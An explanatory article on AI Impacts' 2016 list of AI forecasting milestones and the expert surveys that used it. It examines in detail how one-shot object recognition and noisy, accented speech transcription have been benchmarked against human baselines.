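# Measuring AI progress with lists of tasks: one-shot learning, transcription, voice acting and the comparison of unequal tasks

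## The 2016 list of tasks and how it was made

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often follow its progress with a task list, a fixed set of achievements that AI systems either can or cannot yet do. Examples are folding laundry as fast as a shop employee and transcribing accented speech in a noisy room. Forecasters use the lists to record what AI has done and to ask experts when it will do the rest. AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and consequences of advanced AI, wrote a list of 32 tasks for a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and put it to new samples of researchers in 2022 and 2023.

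Forecasters wanted concrete tasks because the event that interested them most was remote and hard to picture. AI Impacts calls it high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, the stage at which unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A forecast that HLMI is forty years away can't be checked for forty years, but forecasts of nearer achievements can be checked sooner. Respondents expected many of the 32 tasks within a decade. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the first survey, therefore argues that the outcomes would supply "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". However, a researcher who is good at predicting the next five years of speech recognition may still be bad at predicting the next fifty years of AI as a whole. Some of the tasks are also worth forecasting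 for their own sake. AI Impacts' account of the results, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), gives the example of machines that write convincing new Taylor Swift songs, which might end the era of superstar musicians regardless of what they implied about HLMI.

A task on such a list becomes a milestone when forecasters treat it as an event that either has or has not happened by a given date. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) call milestones "a concrete way to judge AI/ML progress". A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, works as a benchmark when researchers count how many of its pictures a program names correctly. A benchmark gives each system a score, so somebody has to decide which score, if any, counts as reaching a milestone. That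 decision usually depends on a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. For example, AI Impacts told its respondents that an early game-playing program outperformed professional game testers on 47% of Atari games, a figure that made sense only because someone had measured how well the testers played.

### The call for tasks

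The list began on 30 March 2016, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked readers of the project's website for tasks that AI could not yet do but might achieve before it surpassed people at everything. Grace (2016) remarked that beating a top human player at the board game Go in a five-game match would have been a good example "until recently". DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in such a match that month.

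Grace named five aims for the selection. The tasks should come from across AI's subfields and be spread over time, with some nearly within reach and others very hard. They should be fairly close to narrow projects, because respondents would find those easier to think about. For example, a two-legged robot that wins a 5-kilometre race is not far from work already under way, whereas winning an interpretive dance-off would take a broader mixture of skills. Grace also wanted tasks that bear on specific hard technical problems, such as one-shot learning (learning to recognise a kind of thing from a single example) or hierarchical planning. Finally, the tasks should be connected to large changes in the world, such as those that would follow if machines replaced all drivers.

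These aims conflict. The automation of paid work is the clearest case of a large change in the world, but much paid work mixes skills, and a preference for tasks close to narrow projects makes such work less likely to be chosen. One reader of the post asked whether Grace had set the dance-off example aside because it was too hard or for some other reason. The finished list reflects what AI researchers were attempting in 2016 more than what people do for a living. By a rough count, eight of the 32 tasks concern games, from poker to StarCraft, three concern robots, and only one, telephone banking, resembles a whole job.

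Another reader, citing the work of José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI, suggested that tasks may be too fine a unit for measuring progress. Separate programs can each master one task while no program can do several. The reader proposed also asking when a single system, with the same architecture, would manage tasks A, B and C together. AI Impacts did not build this into the list. Each of the 32 tasks is separate, and the wording does not require the same system to transcribe speech and read aloud.

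### From the draft to the final wording

Grace's post included thirteen draft tasks, and nearly all of them appear in recognisable form in the final list, AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*. Many became more exact. Winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad became matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students. Proving publishable theorems became proving theorems fit for top journals, which the machine must also think up. The draft StarCraft task had a human-like limit on moves per second, while the final one gives the system a video of the screen and requires it to beat the best players at least half the time.

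The draft version of the one-shot task was considerably easier than the final one. It allowed the system a small number of examples of a new object, "say 10", before it had to recognise the object in new scenes as well as people can. In the final version, the system may "see only one labeled image of a new object". It must then "be able to recognize the object in real world scenes", across a wide variety of settings, "to the extent that a typical human can". AI Impacts gives the example of a platypus. After seeing one picture of the animal, the system should be able to pick out platypuses in nature photographs. The system may train beforehand on labelled images of other objects. According to a note for respondents, deep networks, the layered statistical models behind most recent AI, often needed hundreds of examples at the time.

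For transcription, the draft specified a variety of accents "in a quiet environment". The final task is to "transcribe human speech with a variety of accents in a noisy environment", and to do so "as well as a typical human can". Noise makes transcription harder for machines, but it also hampers human listeners and so lowers the standard the machine has to match. Whether the change made the milestone harder to reach depends on whether noise impairs machines more than people.

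The draft had no task about reading aloud, but a reader commenting on Grace's post proposed speech synthesis that "passes the Turing test to a trained ear". The program would take a written passage and make every decision about pronunciation, stress and pitch so well that nobody could distinguish the result from a voice actor. The corresponding task on the final list is to turn a written text into speech that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor", even when the listener is an expert. The wording is so similar that the comment is probably the source, although the list has no credits. Other suggestions in the thread also resemble final tasks, including writing a best-selling novel and discovering physical laws from observation.

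The three tasks set two kinds of standard. For object recognition and transcription, the standard is a typical person's performance, which a tester could in principle measure and compare with the machine's. For reading aloud, the standard is that an expert can't hear a difference, so the result depends on the judge as well as the recording. The task descriptions don't specify a noise level, a set of pictures or a number of listeners. Elsewhere on the list, the people chosen for comparison range from novices at a computer game to the median clothing-store employee and the fastest runners alive, so "as well as a human" has no single meaning across the 32 tasks.

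### The survey of 2016

The survey opened on 3 May 2016, less than five weeks after the call for tasks, and closed on 28 June. Grace and colleagues had developed the questions in interviews with machine learning researchers. They then invited everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading conferences in the field. Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, the team kept the questionnaire to about twelve minutes and left its subject out of the invitation.

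The software drew four of the 32 tasks at random for each respondent. This kept the survey short, but it meant that each task's published date rests on only a few dozen opinions. The number of people who considered a given task ranged from 24, for StarCraft, to 52, for working out the physical laws of a virtual world. It was 32 for the one-shot task, 33 for transcription and 43 for the voice actor.

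Respondents forecast when a task would become feasible, which AI Impacts defined as when one of the best-resourced labs could get it done in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition separates what the technology can do from what companies would pay for, which is sensible if one wants to measure the technology. For example, a folding robot can count as feasible even if no firm wants to build it. The drawback is that feasibility is hypothetical, so a task can become feasible without anyone performing it or noticing that they could.

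The question itself came in two forms, and each respondent received only one of them. In the fixed-probabilities form, the respondent writes down the number of years until the task has a 10% chance of being feasible, then a 50% chance, then a 90% chance. Someone who answers 5, 10 and 20 thinks the task as likely as not within ten years and would be surprised to wait more than twenty. In the fixed-years form, the respondent gives the chance that the task will be feasible within 10 years, within 20 and within 50. (The methods text of the 2017 paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but the question wording and results that AI Impacts published both have 20.)

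Either way, the respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and three points do not amount to a forecast for every year. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Let F(t) be the probability that the task is feasible within t years, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that go with the respondent's three dates t₁, t₂ and t₃. The procedure chooses the shape and scale that make the following sum as small as possible:

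(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

The group forecast is the plain average of all the individual curves, and the date usually quoted for a task is the year this average reaches 50%.

The two forms are logically equivalent, since answers to both are points on the same curve, but people who received the fixed-years form consistently gave later dates. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that either form produces more accurate forecasts, so they gave both equal weight.

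### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Three further surveys used the list in whole or in part.

| Survey | Authors contacted | Responses | Tasks | Event to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634, from two conferences | 352 | 32 | Task is feasible |
| 2019 | 2,652, from two conferences | 524, with 296 in the forecasting analysis | 18 from the 2016 list and 4 new | Task is achieved and made public |
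| 2022 | About 4,271, from two conferences | 738 | 32 | Task is feasible |
| 2023 | 20,066, from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 39 | Task is feasible |

The 2019 survey was a separate project, though it shared two researchers with the first, and it changed the most important definition. Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", rather than when it would be feasible. They made the change to ease resolution (deciding whether a milestone has been met), because an outsider can look up whether a laboratory has announced a result but can only guess at what it could have built in a year. An achieved task must also have been feasible, so the new event can never come before the old one. An earlier date in 2019 than in 2016 therefore shows a real change of opinion, while a later date may mean only that respondents allowed time for someone to attempt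 the task.

Zhang and colleagues made other changes too. Each respondent saw three milestones, and the fixed-years form asked about 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, much nearer horizons than before. The team lightly reworded the one-shot task and left the wording of the transcription and voice-actor tasks unchanged, but replaced the school history essay with a ten-page college essay and allowed the LEGO-building robot to use specialised hardware. New milestones included winning the finals of a hacking contest and assembling an IKEA chair faster than the median person. The team looked for new milestones with clear criteria for success, and wanted milestones to be high-impact, easy to understand and possible to resolve in the real world, but acknowledged that they could not always have all three. In *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the write-up of the next survey, AI Impacts judged much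 of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts returned to the original definition of "feasible" and all 32 tasks, and it used them again in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept every task "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". There is a good reason to keep them all, since removing each task once it seemed done would have shifted the average forecast from one survey to the next simply because the slow tasks remained. The drawback is that some respondents had to estimate how many years away a task was when they may have thought AI could already do it.

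Between 2016 and 2022, only the background notes were edited. In the sorting task, for example, a note that the Neural Turing Machine, a type of network, had "not been able to do this" was changed to refer to the original version of the network. The full list in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) shows that the three tasks on objects, transcription and reading aloud kept their wording. Even the note that deep networks "currently" need hundreds of examples was still there in October 2023, seven years after AI Impacts wrote it.

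The 2023 survey was by far the largest. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers first ran a pilot in which they offered $50 to one group of authors and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a higher rate, so the organisers extended the payment to everyone. Each respondent again received four random tasks, but there were so many respondents that each task drew around 250 estimates instead of a few dozen.

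That survey was also the first to add tasks to the list, seven in all. Four involve software and machine learning engineering: building a website that handles payments, fine-tuning an openly available language model, finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, and replicating a published machine learning study. The other three are carrying out and writing up a new machine learning study, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and installing the electrical wiring in a new house. All seven descriptions rule out further human input once the work has begun, which the 2016 descriptions hardly ever do. The older tasks mostly describe a performance to match, such as a transcript or a recording, while the newer ones describe a job to finish alone, often from a one-sentence instruction. AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024, but the results were not yet available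 when Grace wrote the organization's *FAQ* on its methods.

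## One-shot learning: recognising an object after seeing it once

The one-shot task on the 2016 list is to match a typical person at recognising an object in real scenes after one labelled picture. Researchers have mostly measured something narrower, because a controlled experiment needs a fixed set of possible answers. They usually run N-way one-shot trials, in which the tester picks N classes of thing that the system has never met and shows it one labelled example of each. The tester then presents a new picture, the query, and the system chooses which of the N classes it belongs to. Most systems compute how similar the query is to each example and choose the closest. The tester repeats this with many sets of classes and reports the share of wrong answers. Random guessing is right one time in N, so its error rate is 95% when N is 20.

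Such a trial is easier than the 2016 task in one important way. The right answer is always among the N options, so the system never has to decide that the object isn't there. Someone who has seen one picture of a platypus and searches nature photographs for another will find none in most of them, and mistaking an otter for a platypus is as much an error as missing a real one.

### Omniglot and its variants

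The best-known test of one-shot learning uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released in 2015. It contains 20 handwritten copies of each of 1,623 characters. Most people can read only one or a few alphabets, so nearly all the characters are new to them. A system may practise on a background set of 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, and is tested on the other 20 alphabets. In the original trial, the participant sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find that character among 20 from the same alphabet, all in someone else's handwriting.

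In *The Omniglot challenge*, a three-year retrospective, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) report a human error rate of 4.5%, which they treat as an upper bound because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. Their own program, Bayesian Program Learning, which builds each character out of pen strokes, got 3.3% of the trials wrong. A simple neural network got 13.5% wrong, and the best network of the time got 8.0% wrong, even with a lot of extra training data.

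By 2018 several networks had error rates of about 4% or less, which looks like human level, but most of those results came from an easier test. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced it in 2016. The characters in each trial come from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart because characters from one alphabet tend to resemble each other. The test also allowed more practice, with 40 background alphabets and three extra characters made from each original by turning it 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

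To see how much these changes mattered, Lake and colleagues took one of the best of the newer methods, the prototypical network, and ran it on the original test. A prototypical network converts each picture into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space, and training moves pictures of the same character close together. The network averages the points for the labelled examples of a class to get a prototype, and assigns the query to the class with the nearest one. With a single example per class, the prototype is simply that example. If f(x) is the point for picture x, q is the query and s₁ to s₂₀ are the examples, the network picks the k for which the distance between f(q) and f(sₖ) is smallest. The same kind of network gave these results:

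| Characters in a trial come from | Background alphabets | Background characters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different alphabets | 40 | 4,800, with rotated copies | 4.0% |
| One alphabet | 30 | 3,856, with rotated copies | 6.0% |
| One alphabet (the original test) | 30 | 964 | 13.7% |
| One alphabet | 5 | 146 | 30.1% |

The method either matches people or makes more than six times as many mistakes, depending on the version of Omniglot. A reader who knows only that a network "scored 96% on Omniglot" can't tell which. The version with five background alphabets is arguably the fairest comparison with people, since few of them have practised on thirty alphabets. Bayesian Program Learning still got only about 4% of those trials wrong. However, the 2016 wording lets the system train on any number of labelled images of other objects. Someone ruling on the milestone could therefore disregard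 the 30% figure, even though it matters to anyone who wants to know whether machines can learn from as little data as people do.

Another reason Lake and colleagues called their challenge unmet in 2019 was that no new algorithm had attempted all five of its tasks together. A single model had to classify characters, work out the strokes that make up a character, draw new examples of it, invent characters that would fit a given alphabet, and invent characters from scratch, all at a human level. Bayesian Program Learning came close. When judges tried to tell its new examples from people's drawings, they were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

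The classification task was solved soon afterwards. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) built a network that compares two pictures part by part, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on the original test without any rotated characters. It got every answer right when it could also use the fact that the 20 queries in a set showed 20 different characters, which let it work partly by elimination. With five background alphabets and no rotated copies, its accuracy was only about 80%. On a standard set of natural photographs it worked well but didn't beat existing methods. A character on a plain background is much easier to isolate than an animal in undergrowth, so even a perfect Omniglot score is weak evidence that a network can recognise objects in real scenes.

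### Why novelty became a problem

In 2016 a platypus counted as new to a system if its developers had left platypuses out of the labelled training pictures. This test no longer works for vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Their developers train them on enormous numbers of images and captions from the web, including many of platypuses. In *FewMMBench* (2026), several openly available models named the objects in pictures correctly more than 85% of the time without any examples, and adding four or eight examples helped little. Such scores show that the models could already recognise the objects, so they provide almost no evidence about learning from one picture.

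The knowledge is uneven, though. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Roboflow100-VL* that a few subjects appear constantly in web data and most appear rarely. They assembled 100 collections of less common images, including X-rays, aerial photographs and pictures of industrial parts, and tested how well models could find 564 classes of object in them. GroundingDINO, a program that locates objects from a written description, scored about 49 out of 100 on an earlier collection of more familiar objects and about 16 on the new one. Robicheaux and colleagues also argue that some things will always be missing from a model's training, because their owners keep them off the internet or because they appear after training ends.

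A tester who wants a new object therefore has to manufacture one, or else show that the system can't have met it.

### Invented objects with invented names

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Novel Visual References Dataset, which covers 90 concepts. Thirty are familiar things such as a chair or a wallet, thirty are hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and thirty resemble nothing that exists. Each has a made-up name; the chair, for example, is called a "blomwich". Image generators produced the original pictures and then altered each one along 11 dimensions, in up to 20 steps. Some alterations are superficial, such as noise or a shift in colour, while others deform the shape or add and remove parts. The dataset contains 19,176 images in all.

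The team tested five models: Qwen-2 VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B, Molmo-2 8B, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was among the strongest of late 2026. The first three are small models that anyone can download, and GPT-4o Mini dates from 2024.

In one experiment, a model saw the original picture with its made-up name, along with four similar-looking pictures with ordinary captions, and then had to fill in the caption of an altered version of the original. Models could learn a name from this single exposure. They used it most readily for objects that resembled nothing real and least readily for familiar ones, and GPT-4o Mini in particular tended to keep calling a chair a chair. Tür and colleagues conclude that models struggle to learn a new concept when it contradicts what they already know. This matters less for the 2016 task, because a model that doesn't say "blomwich" may still have recognised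 the chair, and children too are reluctant to accept a second name for something they can already name.

For comparison with the models, thirty people rated 800 pairs of pictures, each showing an original object and an altered version, from 1 to 7 on whether both could have the same made-up name. Three people judged each pair. Models and people broadly agreed about which alterations matter: missing or added parts and changes of shape mattered most, and colour mattered little. But the models accepted far more alteration. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating was below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models were still between 4 and 6. People were also stricter with new objects than with familiar ones, while the models' ratings barely differed between the two.

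Some of this over-extension may come from a tendency to agree. When the team showed Qwen-2 VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, it gave a 6, meaning "agree", for 30% of them. The team ran this check on only one model. Some of the test pictures are also doubtful, since the team examined 100 of the more heavily altered ones and judged 18% faulty or undesirable. Every test picture is an edited copy of the original, whereas the 2016 task calls for the same object in a different place, from another angle and in different light.

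### New species and rare objects

Newly discovered species come closer to that. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, collected pictures of 285 animals and 12 fungi that biologists have described since 2025, and tested two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The model gets one picture of the new species and three of related species, each marked as positive or negative, and then has to classify a further picture as showing the new species or not. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model accepts the right species and how often it rejects a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

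The two models averaged 0.862 and 0.852. They scored between 0.93 and 0.98 when the other pictures showed only distant relatives, but about 0.76 when those pictures showed species from the same genus. The study compares models only with each other, and a typical person might also struggle to tell two similar frogs apart after one look. Several smaller models that anyone can download did about as well as the frontier models.

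The experiment differs from the 2016 wording in other ways. The researchers cut out each organism and set it on a black background, which removes the clutter of a real scene. They think the species' names are unlikely to appear in the models' training data, but a model released in 2026 could have trained on web pages from 2025. The three negative pictures also give the models information that isn't available in the 2016 task.

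Ogata and colleagues include negative pictures because a single picture doesn't settle what a label means. The paper's title comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined hearing an unknown word, "gavagai", as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean the rabbit, a part of it, or something else about the scene. The paper treats a concept as a set of visual attributes, so a picture with n attributes fits 2ⁿ − 1 concepts, one for each non-empty subset of those attributes. A negative picture eliminates every concept whose attributes all appear in it.

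Suppose the labelled picture shows a cat-shaped animal with woolly skin and stripes. It fits seven concepts, each requiring one or more of those three features. A picture of a dog-shaped animal with wool and stripes, labelled as a negative example, eliminates "woolly", "striped" and "woolly and striped". The four remaining concepts all require the cat shape. A cat-shaped animal with scales and no markings fits "cat-shaped" but not the other three, so the two labelled pictures don't determine how to classify it.

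GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.71 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.75 on artificial animals of this sort. When the models were told that exactly one of shape, texture and pattern mattered, their scores rose to 0.89 and 0.90. Ogata and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from removing the ambiguity. In a follow-up test, though, one downloadable model, Gemma 4 31B, improved when told which attributes to consider, but not when told that only one of them mattered. The 2016 task leaves the same ambiguity, which people resolve with background assumptions, such as that a label on a picture of an animal usually names the species.

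Examples have helped surprisingly little when models look for rare objects in ordinary working images. Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*, tested models on 20 of the Roboflow collections, with ten examples of each class. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the objects, boxes them tightly and raises few false alarms. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 with class names alone, 23.0 when written instructions were added, and 23.9 when example images were added too. For the downloadable Qwen models, adding the images to the instructions lowered the scores, in one case from 11.4 to 7.0. The examples did contain useful information, because Gemini 3 Pro reached 26.4 when the team used a model's mistakes on them to rewrite the written description of each class. The difficulty therefore seems to lie at least partly in how models use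 pictures in a prompt. However, drawing an exact box is a stricter test than recognition, so low scores here don't translate directly into failures on the 2016 task.

### Recognising one particular object

Private belongings are also new to a model trained on web data, since hardly anyone publishes labelled photographs of their own water bottle. Recognising them is a slightly different task, because the model must pick out an individual object rather than a kind of object. The platypus example suggests that AI Impacts meant recognising kinds.

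Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*, gave models a picture of somebody's object and asked whether that same object appeared in a new first-person video. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 82.2% of the time with one picture and 82.5% with all the available pictures, where guessing gives 50%. It still scored 80.6% when a written description replaced the picture. This suggests it relied more on features that can be put into words, such as a blue bottle with a steel lid, than on the fine details that distinguish one blue bottle from another. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that locate an object from examples. Their answers depend heavily on the object's category, so they tend to point at any cup when the right cup is missing. For this reason, *Personalized Object Identification and Localization via In-Context Inference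 with Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires the model to reject pictures in which the particular object doesn't appear.

Scores fall much further when the model has to work out for itself who owns each object. For *Observing Quietly, Assisting Precisely*, Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026) filmed nine people in shared offices and living rooms, then asked systems to answer questions such as "where is my wallet?" by drawing a box on a new picture. AI agents working directly from the video reached a mean average precision of 4.0, and the best purpose-built combination of programs reached 30.3. A system can fail this test by misjudging who owns the wallet, so the test doesn't measure recognition alone. For *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lhim and Park (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about familiar people and belongings,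 many of them in cluttered scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, answered 83% correctly. Recognising the person or object remained a bottleneck across the methods tested.

Few of these studies measure how much people gain from the same examples. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for actions instead of objects. The task was to judge whether a clip shows a named move, such as a particular figure-skating jump. Non-experts who had a written definition were right 69.1% of the time, and three example clips raised that to 82.7%. The same three clips raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 improved from 72.4% to 76.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.0% to 67.2%, so both started slightly ahead of the non-experts and ended well behind. The human figures are majority votes among three people, which are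 usually more accurate than one person's answers, so the gap between the models and a typical person is probably somewhat smaller.

### What a decisive test would need

A direct test of the 2016 wording would first need objects that the system can't have seen before. A workshop could build things to new designs, or the tester could use species that biologists described after the system's training data ends, provided the developer discloses that date. Repeating the test without the labelled picture would help confirm that the objects are new to the system. In the study by Xue and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% with the reference picture and 49% with only the video and the question, so its higher score must have depended on the picture.

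The system would then get one labelled picture of the object and no examples of what the object is not. The test pictures would be whole photographs from many settings, with the object partly hidden in some, absent from many, and replaced by something similar in others. The tester would have to fix this mixture in advance, because the mixture could decide the result. In *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 11 models named animals in ordinary photographs 78% of the time but recognised only 19% of targets in images that disguise them. People recognised 66% of the disguised targets. Those disguises are deliberate and extreme, but the result suggests that choosing harder viewing conditions would favour people.

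To compare the system with the median participant, the tester would have to give people the same test individually and reward them for accuracy. The test would also need many trials if the scores were close. If people and the system are each right about 90% of the time, 1,000 independent trials each give a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points on the difference between them. Reducing that to one point would take roughly 7,000 trials each.

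The survey defines feasibility by what a leading lab could build for the task, but most of the recent tests gave ordinary prompts to general-purpose models. Special training can make a large difference. Yadav and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.0% to 53.5% by training it on about 160,000 clips. A pass by a general-purpose model would show that the task is feasible, but a system built for the task might pass even if a general-purpose model failed.

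## Transcription: matching a typical listener in noise and across accents

The transcription task on the 2016 list requires a system to match a typical listener on speech with varied accents and background noise. Speech researchers had an accepted way to score transcripts long before 2016, which should make this milestone easier to check. But many of the best-known scores come from fairly clear recordings, and tests with noise or accents often have no human scores for comparison.

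### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript against a reference, which is a transcript they treat as correct. A program lines up the two texts using the fewest possible edits and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). The word error rate, or WER, is the total divided by N, the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

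Suppose the reference is "do not send the seven reports to Maria" and a system returns "um do send the 7 report to Maria". The system added "um", left out "not", and wrote "7" for "seven" and "report" for "reports". That makes four errors in eight words, a WER of 50%.

Two of those errors are matters of convention. Most researchers normalise both texts before comparing them, usually by removing capitals, punctuation and filler words and writing all numbers the same way. "Um" and "7" then no longer count as errors, and the WER falls to 25%. The two remaining errors count equally, although one reverses the instruction and the other hardly matters.

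Normalisation noticeably changes the error rates of real systems too. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven current systems on dictated English messages. Normalising the text lowered the error rates on messages from a quiet room by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points, though it barely changed the systems' ranking. The choice of reference transcript also mattered, because the speaker sometimes repeated or corrected a phrase. Google's Gemini had a WER of 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against a record of what the speaker said.

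An overall WER can also hide poor accuracy on the words that matter most. Deepgram's Nova-3, for example, got names right about 10 percentage points less often than other words. Names made up less than 2% of the words, so the gap added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

Reference transcripts are sometimes wrong, so a system that transcribes the speech correctly loses marks. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) found such mistakes in VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of European Parliament speeches. Some models reproduced the mistaken text, and some supplied names and numbers that the researchers had silenced in the audio. This behaviour largely disappeared when a generic synthetic voice read the same content. This suggests that the models had memorised parts of the test, so a low WER on a public collection may overstate how well a model transcribes new speech.

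### The dispute over Switchboard

Human scores on transcription tests vary, as machine scores do. In October 2016, a few months after AI Impacts closed its first survey, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used a standard test from 2000 with two parts. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk freely. Five months later, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported an IBM team's own measurements of people and machines on the same test.

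| Transcriber | WER on Switchboard | WER on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best professional | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft found that machines matched people on both Switchboard and CallHome, while IBM found that they were close on Switchboard but far behind on CallHome. Before either paper, researchers usually quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication".

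The two companies had measured people under different conditions. Microsoft wanted to test professionals "going about their normal everyday business". It already sent dozens of hours of recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, so one week it included the test recordings without mentioning them. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The transcribers worked from the same short, single-speaker segments as the machine, so they couldn't follow the other side of the conversation.

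IBM commissioned three transcribers with good records on earlier projects, and each transcribed the whole test after studying the guidelines for details such as hyphens and partial words. They listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked everything. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that the transcribers also knew they were taking part in an experiment.

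IBM then reported the best of its three transcribers, which explains only part of the gap. After checking, their error rates ranged from 5.1% to 5.6% on Switchboard and from 6.8% to 7.8% on CallHome. Before checking, even the weakest had an error rate of 8.7% on CallHome, well below Microsoft's 11.3%. Saon and colleagues attribute the CallHome difference to their best transcriber leaving out far fewer words. Extra care is a likely reason. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier measurements of how much transcribers of similar telephone speech differ from one another. The figures were 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful work and 9.6% for quick work, so a difference in effort alone can double a human error rate.

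Both human figures are reasonable, since Microsoft's reflects routine professional work and IBM's reflects careful work by skilled people. On Switchboard, whether machines match humans depends on which figure is used. IBM's system, with an error rate of 5.5%, narrowly beat one of the company's three transcribers, whose work had been checked, and lost to the other two. Switchboard also overstated the machines' ability, because 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations.

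Neither company tested the 2016 task as written. They used professionals who could replay the audio, but the task is to match a typical person, who would probably make more mistakes. They also didn't add background noise or compare accents, so their recordings were probably easier than the task requires.

### Listening tests in noise

Researchers test recognition in noise by mixing speech and noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two have equal power. At +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

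The clearest recent comparison is in *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026). Twenty people transcribed English recordings averaging 11 seconds, some clean and some mixed with noise from places such as cafés and bars at −2.5 to +10 dB. Listeners could pause and replay. Several openly available models, including OpenAI's Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet, transcribed the same recordings. The researchers reported word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER.

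| Listener or model | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0, an older model | 96.1% | 70.2% |

In noise, people got about one word in seven wrong, while the two newer models got about one in seventeen to twenty wrong. The older model did about as well as people on clean speech but much worse than them in noise, so a model's accuracy in quiet conditions is a poor guide to its accuracy in noisy ones.

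Some features of the experiment favour the machines. The participants came from "diverse backgrounds" and may not all have been native speakers of English. De Oliveira and colleagues also gave any transcript with more errors than words an accuracy of zero, which limits how much a model's worst failures count against it. Whisper sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and in one case its WER exceeded 2,000%. The recordings came from a collection made up mostly of native speakers of American English, so the experiment compares models with ordinary listeners in noise but not across a variety of accents.

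How well machines compare with human listeners also depends on the kind of noise. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British listeners with Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in pub noise and in speech-shaped noise, a steady sound with the same balance of frequencies as speech. According to *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026), the largest Whisper model beat the listeners in most conditions but only matched them in pub noise. Both people and machines find it harder to separate speech from background voices than from a steady hiss.

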